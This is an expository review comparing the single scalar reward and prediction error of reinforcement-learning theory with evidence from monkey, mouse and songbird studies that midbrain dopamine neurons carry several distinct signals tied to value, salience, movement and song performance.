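# Scalar Reward in AI Agents and the Many Dopamine Signals of the Brain

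## Reward, value and prediction error in machines and in the midbrain

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program, a robot or, in psychology, an animal) learns by trial and error from a reward, a signal of how well it is doing. The reward is usually a scalar, meaning a single number. Dopamine, a chemical long linked to reward, movement and addiction, is released across much of the brain by a small population of neurons in the midbrain. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that brief rises and falls in dopamine resemble the reward prediction error (RPE), a quantity that many reinforcement-learning programs compute at every step and that shows whether things went better or worse than predicted. Schultz, Dayan and Montague set out the resulting theory in 1997, and on its simplest reading the brain also learns from a single number.

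Since about 2009, recordings of dopamine neurons have challenged that interpretation. Some of these neurons respond to threats, novelty, movement or events of no particular value. This might mean that the brain pursues several objectives, or only that it computes with one objective in several ways. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some terms from both AI and neuroscience.

### States, rewards and values

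At each moment the agent is in a state, which describes its situation, and takes an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability that it will take each action in each state. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, illustrates these parts with a small grid called cliffworld, where the agent has to get past a cliff to a goal. The reward is −100 for falling off, +50 for reaching the goal, and −1 for every other step, which encourages the agent to take a short route. The designer has already weighed safety against speed by making one fall as bad as 100 extra steps, and the agent receives only the resulting number.

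The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the agent tries to maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. According to Jensen, γ can be understood as a preference for sooner rewards, as a fixed chance (1 − γ) that the episode ends at each step, or as a technical device that makes learning less noisy.

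Value is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy from there. Reward comes immediately from the environment, whereas value is a forecast that the agent has to learn. Value also depends on how the agent behaves. In Jensen's simulations, squares beside the cliff have a low value for an agent that moves at random, even when they are close to the goal, because the agent often falls. For an agent that follows the best route, the same squares are nearly as valuable as the goal. An action in a state can also have a value, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking it.

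### The temporal-difference error

It might seem that an agent could learn a value only by waiting to see the whole future. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton formalised in 1988, gets round this with a consistency condition. If the values are right, the value of the present state equals, on average, the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Where the estimates are wrong the two sides differ, and the difference is the RPE:

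δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The agent then shifts its estimate a little in the direction of the error:

V(now) ← V(now) + ηδ

Here η, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one prediction error moves the estimate. The error, δ, combines the reward with the change in value from one moment to the next, so it can be positive without any reward if the agent's prospects have improved.

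Suppose a light comes on and juice worth 1 follows one step later, with γ = 1 and η = 0.5. The light comes after long, irregular waits, so the value of the waiting period stays near 0. That value and the value of the moment after the juice can both count as 0 here. Each trial then has two errors. When the light comes on, no juice has arrived yet, so δ = 0 + V(light) − 0 = V(light). When the juice arrives, δ = 1 + 0 − V(light) = 1 − V(light).

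| Trial | V(light) at the start | Error at the light | Error at the time of the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, before any learning | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Second | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| After long training | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| After long training, juice withheld | 1 | +1 | −1 |

At first the error occurs when the juice arrives, but after learning it occurs when the light comes on. With γ = 0.9, the error at the light would level off at 0.9. Fully predicted juice then produces no error, and if the juice doesn't arrive, the error is negative at the moment it was due. When there are more moments between the light and the juice, the error moves back through them one at a time. The textbook chapter *Learning to predict* credits a 2022 experiment by Amo and colleagues with decisive evidence that dopamine responses shift backward gradually in this way.

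The match is not perfect, though. In the table, the response to the light and the dip after a missing reward both have the size of V(light), so they should grow together. But *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that, counting only trials on which the experimenters withheld the reward, the response to the cue emerged after about 25 trials and the dip after about 107. The plain TD model above does not explain this gap, but a modified version in which the animal learns the association first and the timing of the reward later might.

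An animal also cannot store a separate value for every situation it might meet. Researchers usually assume that it represents each situation as a set of features, such as light on or tone on, and adds up the learned weights of the features present. The weight w of a feature x then changes by Δw = ηxδ, with the same δ for every feature. Psychologists had found behavioural evidence of this shared error decades earlier. If a light already fully predicts juice and a tone is then added, the summed prediction is still 1, so the error at the juice is 0 and the animal learns little or nothing about the tone. Leon Kamin showed this effect, called blocking, in rats in the 1960s.

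### Actor and critic

An agent must choose actions as well as predict reward. One common design divides the agent into an actor, which holds the policy and chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value and produces the error signal. Suppose the left of two levers always gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. At first the actor presses each lever half the time, and the critic's estimate is 0.5. A left press produces an error of δ = 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so the critic raises its estimate and the actor becomes more likely to press left. A right press produces an error of −0.5, so the critic lowers its estimate and the actor becomes less likely to press right. As the actor comes to favour the left lever, the critic's estimate rises towards 1 and the error from a left press shrinks towards 0.

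A single number trains both parts of this design, which is much of its appeal as a model of the brain. An agent can also work without a separate actor. In the Q-learning algorithm, for example, it learns the value of each action directly and picks the action with the highest value.

### Dopamine neurons and their targets

Most midbrain dopamine neurons sit in two adjacent areas, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra. Their main target is the striatum, the input stage of the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei deep beneath the cortex. In rodents, according to the review *Dysregulation of Midbrain Dopamine System and the Pathophysiology of Schizophrenia*, the more medial neurons of the VTA project to the ventral striatum, including the nucleus accumbens, while the more lateral neurons of the substantia nigra project to the dorsal striatum. Primates have the same medial-to-lateral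 order, but some neurons equivalent to those in the rodent VTA lie within the primate substantia nigra, so the area names do not correspond exactly between rodents and primates.

Textbooks often add that the VTA serves reward and the substantia nigra serves movement. *Integrating the Roles of Midbrain Dopamine Circuits in Behavior and Neuropsychiatric Disease* calls that split oversimplified. The split also leaves out the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, which in mice has its own dopamine pathway from neurons at the far lateral edge of the midbrain group. *Subthalamic nucleus exclusively evokes dopamine release in the tail of the striatum* describes this pathway and notes that midbrain dopamine neurons branch little between regions, with most serving a single one. This wiring would allow the brain to send different signals to different regions, but recordings are needed to show whether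 it does.

The striatum is part of a loop that runs from the cortex to the striatum, through the output nuclei of the basal ganglia to the thalamus, and back to the frontal cortex. Other outputs go to the motor networks of the brainstem. There are several such loops. According to LibreTexts' *Basal Ganglia Action Selection and Reinforcement Learning*, the loop through the orbitofrontal cortex helps to update how rewarding an outcome is, and the loop through the anterior cingulate cortex helps to update the demands of acting, such as time and effort.

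Dopamine is thought to drive learning at the synapses between cortical and striatal neurons. If cortical activity represents the features x and striatal activity represents the value, then the strengths of these synapses are the weights w. *Learning to predict* assigns value estimates to the ventral striatum and policy changes to the dorsal striatum, which would make them roughly the critic and the actor. The equation Δw = ηxδ does not fully match these synapses, because it requires only cortical activity and the error, whereas the synapses change only when cortical activity, striatal activity and dopamine coincide. The chapter suggests that striatal neurons combine their inputs non-linearly, which would make the weight change depend on striatal activity too.

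The striatum has two main kinds of projection neuron, named for the dopamine receptor they carry. D1 neurons connect directly to the output nuclei and, on the standard account, release an action from inhibition. D2 neurons work through a longer route and hold actions back. Dopamine makes D1 neurons more excitable and D2 neurons less so. It also seems to push their learning in opposite directions, with a burst strengthening the active inputs to D1 neurons and a dip strengthening those to D2 neurons. The same dopamine signal can therefore have two different effects in the same patch of tissue.

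### Recording dopamine and changing it

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from differences in what each instrument can detect. The oldest method is electrical recording, in which a fine electrode beside a dopamine neuron detects its individual spikes with millisecond timing. Because this method records one cell at a time, it shows how cells differ from one another. It does not measure how much dopamine the axon releases or, without further tests, show which region the axon supplies.

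In fibre photometry, researchers make chosen cells produce a protein whose fluorescence changes with either dopamine or calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. An optical fibre in the brain delivers light and collects the fluorescence. The signal comes from all the labelled tissue within about 50 to 400 micrometres of the fibre's tip (Simpson, Akam and colleagues, 2023, *Lights, fiber, action! A primer on in vivo fiber photometry*). The method can follow a chosen pathway in a moving animal for months, but it averages over many axons. If half of them become more active at some event and the other half less, the trace may stay flat.

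Simpson and colleagues also list pitfalls that matter for later disputes. The brightness is not an absolute measure of dopamine, and laboratories usually rescale it for each session, so comparing the size of responses between regions requires care. Movement can shift the brain against the fibre and produce a false signal, which is a problem when testing whether dopamine tracks movement. Behavioural variables also tend to be correlated. In one of their examples, dopamine in a choice task seemed to depend on a trial's outcome before the outcome was known. It actually depended on the animal's prediction, which correlated with the outcome, and the apparent effect of the outcome disappeared once the analysis included that prediction.

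Optogenetics lets researchers switch chosen neurons on or off with light, after giving them a light-sensitive protein. They can then test whether a burst of dopamine at a particular moment causes an animal to learn. However, artificial stimulation tends to drive many neurons at once, in patterns that may never occur naturally. *Current approaches to characterize micro- and macroscale circuit mechanisms of Parkinson's disease* lists such unphysiological conditions among the method's main limitations. A positive result shows that dopamine can cause learning, but leaves open whether it does so naturally.

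### Four things that can be single or several

The claim that the brain has "several dopamine signals" could be about the reward, the value estimate, the error signal or the final choice. These are separate questions, and answering one settles little about the others.

The reward in the equation is one number, but a brain need not contain a single physical signal that matches it. The r can stand for the combined effect of many circuits that assess taste, warmth, pain and so on, provided that something adds up their signals before learning takes place. There is some evidence that this does not always happen. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) describes an experiment by Murdoch and colleagues on songbirds. Flashes of strobe light taught the birds to avoid a place but did not change their song, while bursts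 of noise changed their song but did not teach them to avoid a place. If both punishments fed into one number that went out to both learning systems, each punishment should have affected both behaviours. The result therefore counts against a single broadcast number in these birds, although some gate further downstream might still explain it. It is not direct evidence about dopamine.

An agent can learn several value functions from a single reward. One critic might use γ = 0.5 and give weight mainly to the next few moments, and another might use γ = 0.99 and give weight to rewards much further ahead, with both learning from the same juice. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) list a single value function among the assumptions of the classical dopamine model and report that several groups now propose parallel value functions in different dopamine neurons.

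The error signal is the easiest to misread, because a single reward can produce opposite errors in different neurons. For example, a spout gives juice worth 1 on half of all trials and nothing on the rest, and two dopamine neurons each have their own estimate of what it will give. Neuron A's estimate moves at a rate of 0.3 when the reward is better than expected and 0.1 when it is worse. Neuron B's rates are the reverse. A's estimate settles around 0.75, where the upward steps (0.3 × 0.25) balance the downward ones (0.1 × 0.75), and by the same arithmetic B's settles around 0.25. If the spout then gives a half-sized drop, worth 0.5, the error is −0.25 for A and +0.25 for B. An experimenter recording from both cells would see one go quiet while the other fired, and might conclude that they serve different goals, even though both are responding to the same reward. A photometry fibre over both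 sets of axons might detect no change. This scheme is a simple form of distributional reinforcement learning. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* reports that dopamine neurons differ in how steeply they respond to positive and negative errors, in line with such models.

An agent can also have many prediction errors because it predicts more than reward. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) reviews the successor representation, in which the agent learns how often it will visit each state in the future. The agent has a separate TD error for every state, and combines these forecasts with the reward only when it needs a value. Suppose a light has always led to orange juice and one day leads to apple juice that is just as good. The RPE is 0, but the error is −1 for the state "orange juice" and +1 for "apple juice". These two are sensory prediction errors,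 which are about what happens rather than how good it is. Different neurons may also carry parts of one ordinary RPE, each computed from a different feature of the situation.

*Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty* (Gershman, 2017) proposes a model in which each cue has its own learning rate, which falls as the animal grows more certain about that cue. A single prediction error can then change the weight of a new cue a great deal and that of a familiar cue hardly at all, so it would also be hasty to infer several errors from uneven learning.

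An animal at a fork can go left or right but not both, so something must rank the options, however many rewards, values and errors the animal has. Any rule that turns a list of numbers into one number for ranking options is a scalarization. In cliffworld, the designer applied the rule before the agent received any reward. A brain could apply one when it computes reward, after it has learned separate values, or only in the final competition between actions. It may not always need one. A songbird can change where it perches and what it sings at the same time. When two learning systems control different muscles, the brain doesn't have to choose between their actions unless those actions interfere with each other.

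## One uniform signal and its first exceptions, 1997–2016

The case for a single dopamine signal began with Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, who from the 1980s recorded dopamine neurons one at a time in awake monkeys working for food or juice. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued that these neurons' firing matched the error in TD learning.

### What the monkey recordings matched

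A typical dopamine neuron fired the same short burst when the monkey touched a small piece of apple or received a drop of juice. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce this burst. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded to rewards this way. New objects that made the monkey turn and look also produced a burst, but usually only for the first few presentations. The 1997 paper therefore already included one response with no obvious connection to reward.

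In one task, an untrained monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, the dopamine neuron fired a burst after the monkey got juice as a reward. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light. The burst now followed the light, and the juice no longer affected the neuron's firing. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. That moment came more than a second after the light and no cue marked it, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of the time. In another experiment, the juice arrived half a second early or late. The burst returned in both cases, but the dip at the usual time appeared only when the juice was late.

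A TD model reproduces the main pattern if it tracks the time since the cue. Schultz, Dayan and Montague treated the light as a series of signals, one for each moment after it came on, and gave each signal its own weight. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over time. In their simulation, two cues came at steps 10 and 20 and the reward at step 60, and with training the prediction error moved from the reward to the first cue. They also made the testable prediction that after a monkey has learned that one light leads to a second light and then to juice, leaving out the second light should cause a dip in dopamine firing at the moment it was due, even though the light itself is not a reward.

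### Why one number seemed right

Some of the appeal of a single number came from anatomy. Inputs from many brain regions converge on the small population of dopamine neurons, and Schultz, Dayan and Montague assumed that this convergence reduces them to one scalar. Montague and colleagues (1996) described dopamine neurons' projections to targets that include limbic structures and the prefrontal cortex. Each axon also branches widely, and dopamine can spread into the fluid around cells as well as crossing synapses. Dopamine released this way seems poorly suited to carrying different signals to neighbouring striatal neurons. The signal could still differ between distant regions, because most dopamine neurons project to only one region.

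Another argument is that an animal choosing between a drink and a meal needs a single scale on which to compare them. Dopamine responses seem to follow such a scale. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (Schultz, 2019) describes a monkey that preferred blackcurrant juice to the same amount of orange juice. When a picture predicted either juice with equal probability, the monkey's dopamine neurons responded as though the picture had predicted the average value of the two juices, so blackcurrant produced a positive error and orange a negative one. *The phasic dopamine signal maturing* (Schultz, Stauffer and Lak, 2017) reports that dopamine signals also reflect how delay, risk, effort and a shortage of salt change a reward's value to the animal.

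A single reward signal could include a term for information as well as terms for food and drink. *Dopamine in motivational control* (Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka, 2010) describes an experiment in which monkeys strongly preferred a cue that revealed the size of a coming reward to an uninformative cue. The chance to see the informative cue excited dopamine neurons, in line with the strength of the monkeys' preference.

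An animal's need to compare options is a reason to expect a single scale when it chooses, but it could still learn separate values and combine them only then. The juice experiments are more informative because they suggest that values have already been converted to one scale by the time these dopamine neurons fire.

Blocking experiments can test whether animals learn from one shared error signal or from separate errors for different rewards. Suppose a light predicts food worth 1. The experimenter then adds a tone and replaces the food with water, also worth 1. If the animal has only one error signal, the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and it learns nothing about the tone. If it has separate errors for food and water, the water error is +1 because the light didn't predict water, and the tone should come to predict water. In some experiments animals learn little about the added cue, an effect called transreinforcer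 blocking. This favours a shared error, although it doesn't show that dopamine carries it.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague described their theory more cautiously than later summaries did. They wrote that a scalar signal might be enough only for a simple model with a limited range of choices, and that more realistic behaviour requires vector signals about the type of reward and the features of the cues. Without these, an animal "may learn to approach food when it is actually thirsty". They expected other brain structures to supply those details while dopamine supplied a scalar error as the teaching signal. They also thought it reasonable for errors to go mainly to the regions that had made the predictions, so that one region would not have to deal with another's bad predictions.

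### Forty neurons on one curve

If dopamine is a broadcast, any small sample of dopamine neurons should carry roughly the same signal. In *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*, Eshel, Tian and colleagues (2016) tested this in mice and found the strongest evidence for uniformity from this period. They used optogenetics to identify which recorded cells were dopaminergic, and recorded only from the lateral part of the VTA.

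In the first experiment, thirsty mice received between 0.1 and 20 microlitres of water. The water came without warning on some trials, and on others it followed an odour that signalled when it would come but not how much. Eshel and colleagues recorded 170 neurons and identified 40 as dopaminergic by their response to light. The largest reward raised firing by about 2 spikes per second in some of these cells and by almost 30 in others, but the shape of the response was nearly the same. One curve, multiplied by a single number for each neuron, explained on average 84 per cent of the variation in a neuron's responses to the different amounts. Allowing each neuron its own threshold, below which a reward had no effect, did not improve the fit.

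The effect of expectation followed the same pattern. For 2.5 microlitres of water, the average response was 5 spikes per second above baseline when the water was unexpected and 1.8 when it followed the odour. One of the example neurons fired 7.5 spikes per second to the unexpected water, 1.5 times the average. Multiplying the average response to expected water by the same factor gives 2.7, and this neuron fired about 3. Expectation therefore removed more spikes from strongly responding neurons, but roughly the same proportion of their response.

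The second experiment kept the amount of water fixed, while odours predicted its delivery with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent. The researchers identified 31 dopamine neurons. Compared with completely unexpected water, the three levels of expectation reduced the response by about 8, 54 and 80 per cent. Each reduction applied across the population, so Eshel and colleagues could describe the responses with one number for the neuron and another for the task.

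The neurons also varied together from trial to trial. When one neuron responded more strongly or weakly than usual to an event, another recorded at the same time tended to do the same. This correlation almost vanished when the researchers compared one neuron's response with the other's on the neighbouring trial, so slow drift in the recordings could not explain it. Because the neurons shared this noise, averaging over many of them would cancel little of it. Eshel and colleagues suggested that a target cell might need only one dopamine input to receive the full signal.

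These results came from a single small brain area, in mice that only had to smell an odour and lick. Eshel and colleagues noted that neurons might differ more from one another in other areas, or in tasks involving memory or a wider range of unpleasant events. They named neurons that project to the tail of the striatum as likely candidates, because those receive a different pattern of inputs. Water was the only reward, so the experiment could not show whether the same neurons would combine water and food in a single signal.

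The results for unpleasant events were less consistent. Neurons that responded strongly to water usually also showed the largest drops in firing when an expected reward failed to come or when air hit the mouse's face. But some neurons that responded weakly to water showed no drop after the air puff, or even a net rise. The analysis also left out a brief excitation before the drop, which Eshel and colleagues thought might occur because the air valve sounded like the water valve. By then, researchers disagreed mainly about whether this kind of early burst is part of the prediction error.

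### Neurons that good and bad events both excite

If a dopamine neuron encodes value, reward should excite it and punishment should inhibit it. Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009), in *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals*, tested this in monkeys that learned to associate some cues with a liquid reward and others with an air puff to the face. Only some of the dopamine neurons fit this pattern. Others fired more for both kinds of cue. The response to the air-puff cues also grew with the probability of a puff, which suggests that it depended on the prediction and not only on seeing a picture.

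Bromberg-Martin and colleagues turned this result into a general scheme in which rewards excite value-coding neurons and aversive events inhibit them. These neurons support seeking goals, evaluating outcomes and learning values. Both rewards and aversive events excite salience-coding neurons, which support orienting, cognition and general motivation. Salience means how strongly an event stands out because it matters to the animal, whether it is good or bad. The scheme also includes an alerting signal, which unexpected and potentially important stimuli trigger in both types of neuron.

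Suppose juice is worth +1 to a monkey and an air puff −1. A value neuron would respond with +1 and −1, and a salience neuron with +1 and +1. The monkey could not use the salience signal to choose which event to approach, but could use it to pay attention to both or to learn quickly from either. A brain with both kinds of neuron would have more than one dopamine signal, but it could calculate salience from the same estimate of value by ignoring the sign. The scheme therefore challenges the idea of a single broadcast much more directly than the idea of a single reward.

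In 2008, Lammel and colleagues sorted dopamine neurons by the region their axons reach. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues cite this work and a study by Margolis and colleagues as evidence that VTA neurons with different targets can have different cellular properties. Such neurons might also respond differently to the same event, and an experimenter who averages over the VTA would miss the difference. However, different cellular properties do not prove that the neurons send different signals, and Eshel and colleagues noted that dopamine neurons with different targets mostly receive rather similar inputs.

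In 2012 Lammel and colleagues stimulated particular inputs to the VTA. One came from the lateral habenula, a small structure whose neurons fire more when an outcome is bad or worse than expected. Stimulating its axons in the VTA made mice avoid the place where they received the stimulation, and the researchers found signs of excitation in some dopamine neurons. This seemed to show how bad outcomes could excite dopamine neurons.

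### Schultz's two-component reply

Schultz replied that many of these experiments had treated two successive responses as one, an argument he developed in 2016 and restated with Stauffer and Lak in 2017. On this account, almost any sufficiently strong event first produces a brief burst, before the brain has identified it. A second component then encodes the prediction error, rising if the event is better than predicted and falling if it is worse. In monkeys, the first component usually appears about 75 to 125 milliseconds after a stimulus, and the second after about 120 to 250.

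The two parts often overlap, because a monkey can recognise a simple picture almost at once. They separate when the stimulus takes longer to judge. In one experiment, monkeys earned juice by correctly judging which way a cloud of dots was moving, which was easier when more of the dots moved together. The first burst was the same at every level of difficulty, while the later response grew with the monkey's chance of being right. When unexpected juice starts to flow, the neurons likewise respond the same way at first whatever the eventual amount, and only the later response depends on how much the monkey gets. Eshel and colleagues also saw an early peak unrelated to value in their mice, followed by one that varied with the amount of water.

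According to Schultz, Stauffer and Lak, four things make the first burst larger:

- the physical intensity of the stimulus
- a setting in which the animal often receives rewards
- a resemblance to something that predicts reward
- novelty

An air puff or a loud tone can therefore excite a dopamine neuron because it is sudden and strong, even if its unpleasantness does not excite the neuron. An experiment without rewards could be especially misleading, because much of the second component would be missing and the first would look like the neuron's whole response.

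To separate intensity from unpleasantness, Fiorillo and colleagues gave monkeys juice mixed with denatonium, which is extremely bitter. They first measured how much the monkeys disliked it. A monkey was equally willing to take 180 microlitres of apple juice with a weak denatonium solution or 80 microlitres of juice alone, so the bitterness reduced the drink's value by the equivalent of 100 microlitres of juice. A stronger solution cancelled the value of all 180 microlitres. The drops had the same volume at both strengths, so they should have felt much the same in the mouth. The dopamine neurons' excitation weakened as the bitterness increased, but it should have grown if unpleasantness itself had been exciting them.

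The same method showed that many supposedly aversive stimuli, including some air puffs and tones, had little or no measurable negative value for the monkeys. This helps Schultz's case, since a response to a harmless puff is poor evidence for a response to punishment. But it also means the experiments provide little information about how these neurons would react to something a monkey badly wants to avoid.

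A cue's resemblance to reward cues can also have a large effect on how dopamine neurons respond to it. In an earlier study, a picture that predicted an air puff excited 16 per cent of dopamine neurons when the reward cue was a sound, and 65 per cent when the reward cue was also a picture. The puff was just as unpleasant in both cases, so unpleasantness alone cannot explain the difference.

Schultz also proposed that some excitations might reflect relief at the end of a punishment, which is itself rewarding. In rats, dopamine in the striatum fell when the animals received a foot shock and rose when they avoided one. He added that some of the recorded cells may not have been dopamine neurons. The review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes a study in which the midbrain neurons excited by aversive stimuli turned out not to be dopaminergic, while chemically identified dopamine neurons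 fired less.

If the first component is only a crude detector, it could teach the animal the wrong thing. Schultz argued that it lets the animal start preparing a response a few tens of milliseconds sooner, and that the second component arrives in time to cancel a mistake. For this to work, the brain must keep the two components separate. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues note that changes in firing lasting 100 to 500 milliseconds can alter dopamine levels in the target regions for several seconds, so some of the timing clear in the spikes may be lost by the time dopamine reaches its receptors.

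### Which exceptions the reply covers

The reply explains short, early bursts to air puffs, loud sounds, new objects and cues that look like reward cues well. It also overlaps with the theory it was meant to answer, because the alerting signal of Bromberg-Martin and colleagues closely resembles Schultz's first component. Both sides accept that dopamine neurons respond early to potentially important events, but they disagree about what remains after that response. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues expect two types of neuron, whereas Schultz, Stauffer and Lak expect one population that varies gradually in its sensitivity to physical impact.

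The reply has more trouble explaining the cues in air-puff experiments. *Updating dopamine reward signals* compares aversive cues, which excited 35 to 65 per cent of dopamine neurons, with unpredicted air puffs, which excited fewer than 15 per cent. If physical intensity or motivational salience explained the responses, the puffs should have excited more neurons than the cues, because a puff of air in the face has more impact than a small picture and should matter more to the animal than a warning of it. Schultz can appeal to resemblance and to the rewarding setting, and the rise from 16 to 65 per cent supports him. But nearly every monkey in these experiments worked for juice, so the setting could be used to explain almost any unexpected burst. The effect of puff probability in Matsumoto and Hikosaka's experiment is similarly hard to explain. Schultz suggested that the cues may have differed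 in physical strength, but nobody had measured whether they did.

The reply covers Lammel's results only in part. Schultz, Stauffer and Lak accept that dopamine neurons differ in their inputs, chemistry and targets, and claim only that the neurons' prediction errors are alike. They proposed that the stimulation in the habenula experiment had mainly inhibited dopamine neurons, which would make a place less attractive without any aversive excitation. The signs of excitation might then come from a rebound after the inhibition ended. Schultz had also questioned whether the excited cells were dopaminergic, but he withdrew that objection in the 2017 paper because Lammel and colleagues had identified the cells by staining them.

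By 2019 Schultz had softened his position. New experiments had found dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum and in part of the nucleus accumbens that responded to air puffs, loud sounds or foot shocks and only weakly to reward. As animals learned that a cue predicted a shock, the response in the nucleus accumbens moved from the shock to the cue. The cue's physical intensity had not changed, so intensity alone could not explain the shift, although Schultz thought surprise might. Stimulating the dopamine axons in the tail made mice avoid things, which he accepted as a sign of "a truly aversive function". He still doubted that these neurons carry a general signal of negative value, because bitter quinine did not excite them even though the animals disliked it. Leaving out an expected shock did not produce a dip in the nucleus accumbens signal, so that signal was not simply a prediction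 error for punishment.

The two-component account was not meant to explain the slower changes in dopamine that accompany large movements. Schultz saw these changes, both increases and decreases, in only some of the dopamine neurons he recorded in monkeys in the 1980s. He attributed them to a general activation of behaviour, separate from the prediction error.

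## Dopamine signals tied to movement and action, 2016–2025

Schultz had attributed movement-related dopamine to a slow, general activation of behaviour. Finer recordings then revealed movement signals as brief as the reward signals. In *Rapid signalling in distinct dopaminergic axons during locomotion and reward*, Howe and Dombeck (2016) imaged individual dopamine axons in mice running on a treadmill with their heads held still. Axons in the dorsal striatum became active during spontaneous running, typically for less than a second at a time. They were largely distinct from the axons that responded to unexpected rewards, which were more common in the nucleus accumbens.

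Other groups had found reward responses in the same parts of the midbrain and striatum, so most dopamine neurons might still signal reward, with some also signalling movement. Azcorra, Gaertner and colleagues (2023), in *Unique functional responses differentially map onto genetic subtypes of dopamine neurons*, tested this by sorting neurons of the substantia nigra by the genes they express. In each group of mice, only one genetic subtype produced a calcium indicator. The researchers used photometry to record activity in that subtype's axons while the mice ran on a treadmill and received water or a puff of air to the face at unpredictable times.

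One of the known subtypes gave inconsistent results. Some of its axons were active when the mouse sped up and ignored water, while others did the opposite. Azcorra and colleagues therefore measured gene activity in more than 12,000 dopamine neurons and found a further subtype within it, marked by the gene Anxa1. The three subtypes they compared, each named after a marker gene, behaved differently:

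| Subtype | During running | Unexpected water | Air puff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calb1 | Active after the mouse slows down | Large rise, larger for more water | Smaller rise |
| Vglut2 | Active after the mouse slows down, with a longer delay | Rise, with no detectable effect of amount | Larger rise |
| Anxa1 | Active after the mouse speeds up | Almost no response | Fall |

These patterns came from 6 to 12 mice per subtype. The differences between Calb1 and Anxa1 axons persisted in a part of the striatum where the two overlap, so location alone does not explain them. A clustering algorithm given only the responses grouped 39 of 43 recordings by their correct genetic subtype, compared with about a third expected from guessing.

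The Anxa1 result is hard to reconcile with a reward signal that reaches every dopamine neuron. It does not establish what the movement signal is for, because the mice had nothing to learn and the experiment could not test whether the signal shrinks when a movement is predictable. Photometry could also have hidden differences between cells of one subtype. Engelhard and colleagues had already found dopamine neurons in the VTA that respond to movement and other variables as well as to reward.

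Dopamine neurons can respond differently to the same source of information. *Parkinson's Disease-vulnerable and -resilient dopamine neurons display opposite responses to excitatory input* reports that stimulating inputs from two deep brain nuclei excited Vglut2 neurons and inhibited Anxa1 neurons. A single event elsewhere in the brain could therefore produce opposite dopamine signals.

### A reward confined to the song circuit

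Song learning provides clearer evidence of a separate reward. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises for about two months until his song resembles it. He gets no food or juice for singing well. In 2016, Gadagkar and colleagues recorded VTA neurons that project to Area X, the part of the songbird's basal ganglia involved in singing. Gadagkar describes the experiment in *Dopamine for performance evaluation*.

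The researchers chose one syllable of each bird's song. Half the times the bird sang it, a loudspeaker played a 50-millisecond snippet of another syllable over it, so that the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more after an undistorted one, at the moment when the distortion would have come. The undistorted syllable was just the bird's normal song, so the extra firing suggests the bird had come to expect something worse.

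A second test varied that expectation by distorting one syllable half the time and another 20 per cent of the time. If a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, the bird should expect 0.5 from the first and 0.8 from the second. A clean version produces an error of +0.5 for the first syllable and +0.2 for the second. As predicted, the neurons responded less to clean versions of the second syllable. Gadagkar calls this signal a performance prediction error. It has the same form as an RPE, but the reward term is how good the song sounds to the bird.

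This signal also appears to drive learning. Two groups reported in 2018 that stimulating the dopamine axons in Area X whenever a bird sang a syllable at a certain pitch shifted the syllable towards that pitch. Inhibiting the axons at those moments shifted it away. According to *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*, young finches copy their tutor's song poorly if they lose dopamine in Area X during the learning period.

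Murdoch, Chen and Goldberg (2018), in *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, report that fewer than 15 per cent of the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA) project to the song circuit, and that these were the ones that encoded song errors. Most of the others encoded nothing about singing, although many became active when the birds heard a burst of noise.

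Those noise responses may help to explain the behavioural experiment from the same paper, in which noise attracted birds to a perch but also changed their song. When one of two perches triggered the noise, five birds spent 86 per cent of their perching time on it, and when the researchers switched the noise to the other perch, the birds moved there. Yet the same birds raised the pitch of a syllable to avoid the noise. A gate on a single reward signal could not explain both results, because blocking a signal cannot turn a reward into a punishment. The birds also preferred the noisy perch while they were singing, so the noise did not simply become unpleasant during song.

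In these birds, the reward seems to differ between circuits. The song circuit learns from how well the song matches a memory, and the circuit for moving around learns from something else. *Correctness is its own reward* argues that an animal practising without outside rewards must construct an internal reward function. A local reward is useful because a bird that sings a good note beside a predator should learn to repeat the note without learning to prefer that perch. The experiments do not show how a brain would settle a conflict between two local rewards, since singing and perching seldom interfere with each other.

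### Learning or immediate movement

Dopamine also affects behaviour as it happens. People with advanced Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, struggle to start moving. They can still move, though, and some will get up and run if a fire alarm sounds. Berke (2018), in *What does dopamine mean?*, asks how a cell in the striatum can distinguish a rise in dopamine that signals it to learn from one that signals movement. Researchers have the same difficulty when they record a dopamine burst during a movement, because the burst could be helping to produce that movement or changing the chance that the animal will repeat it.

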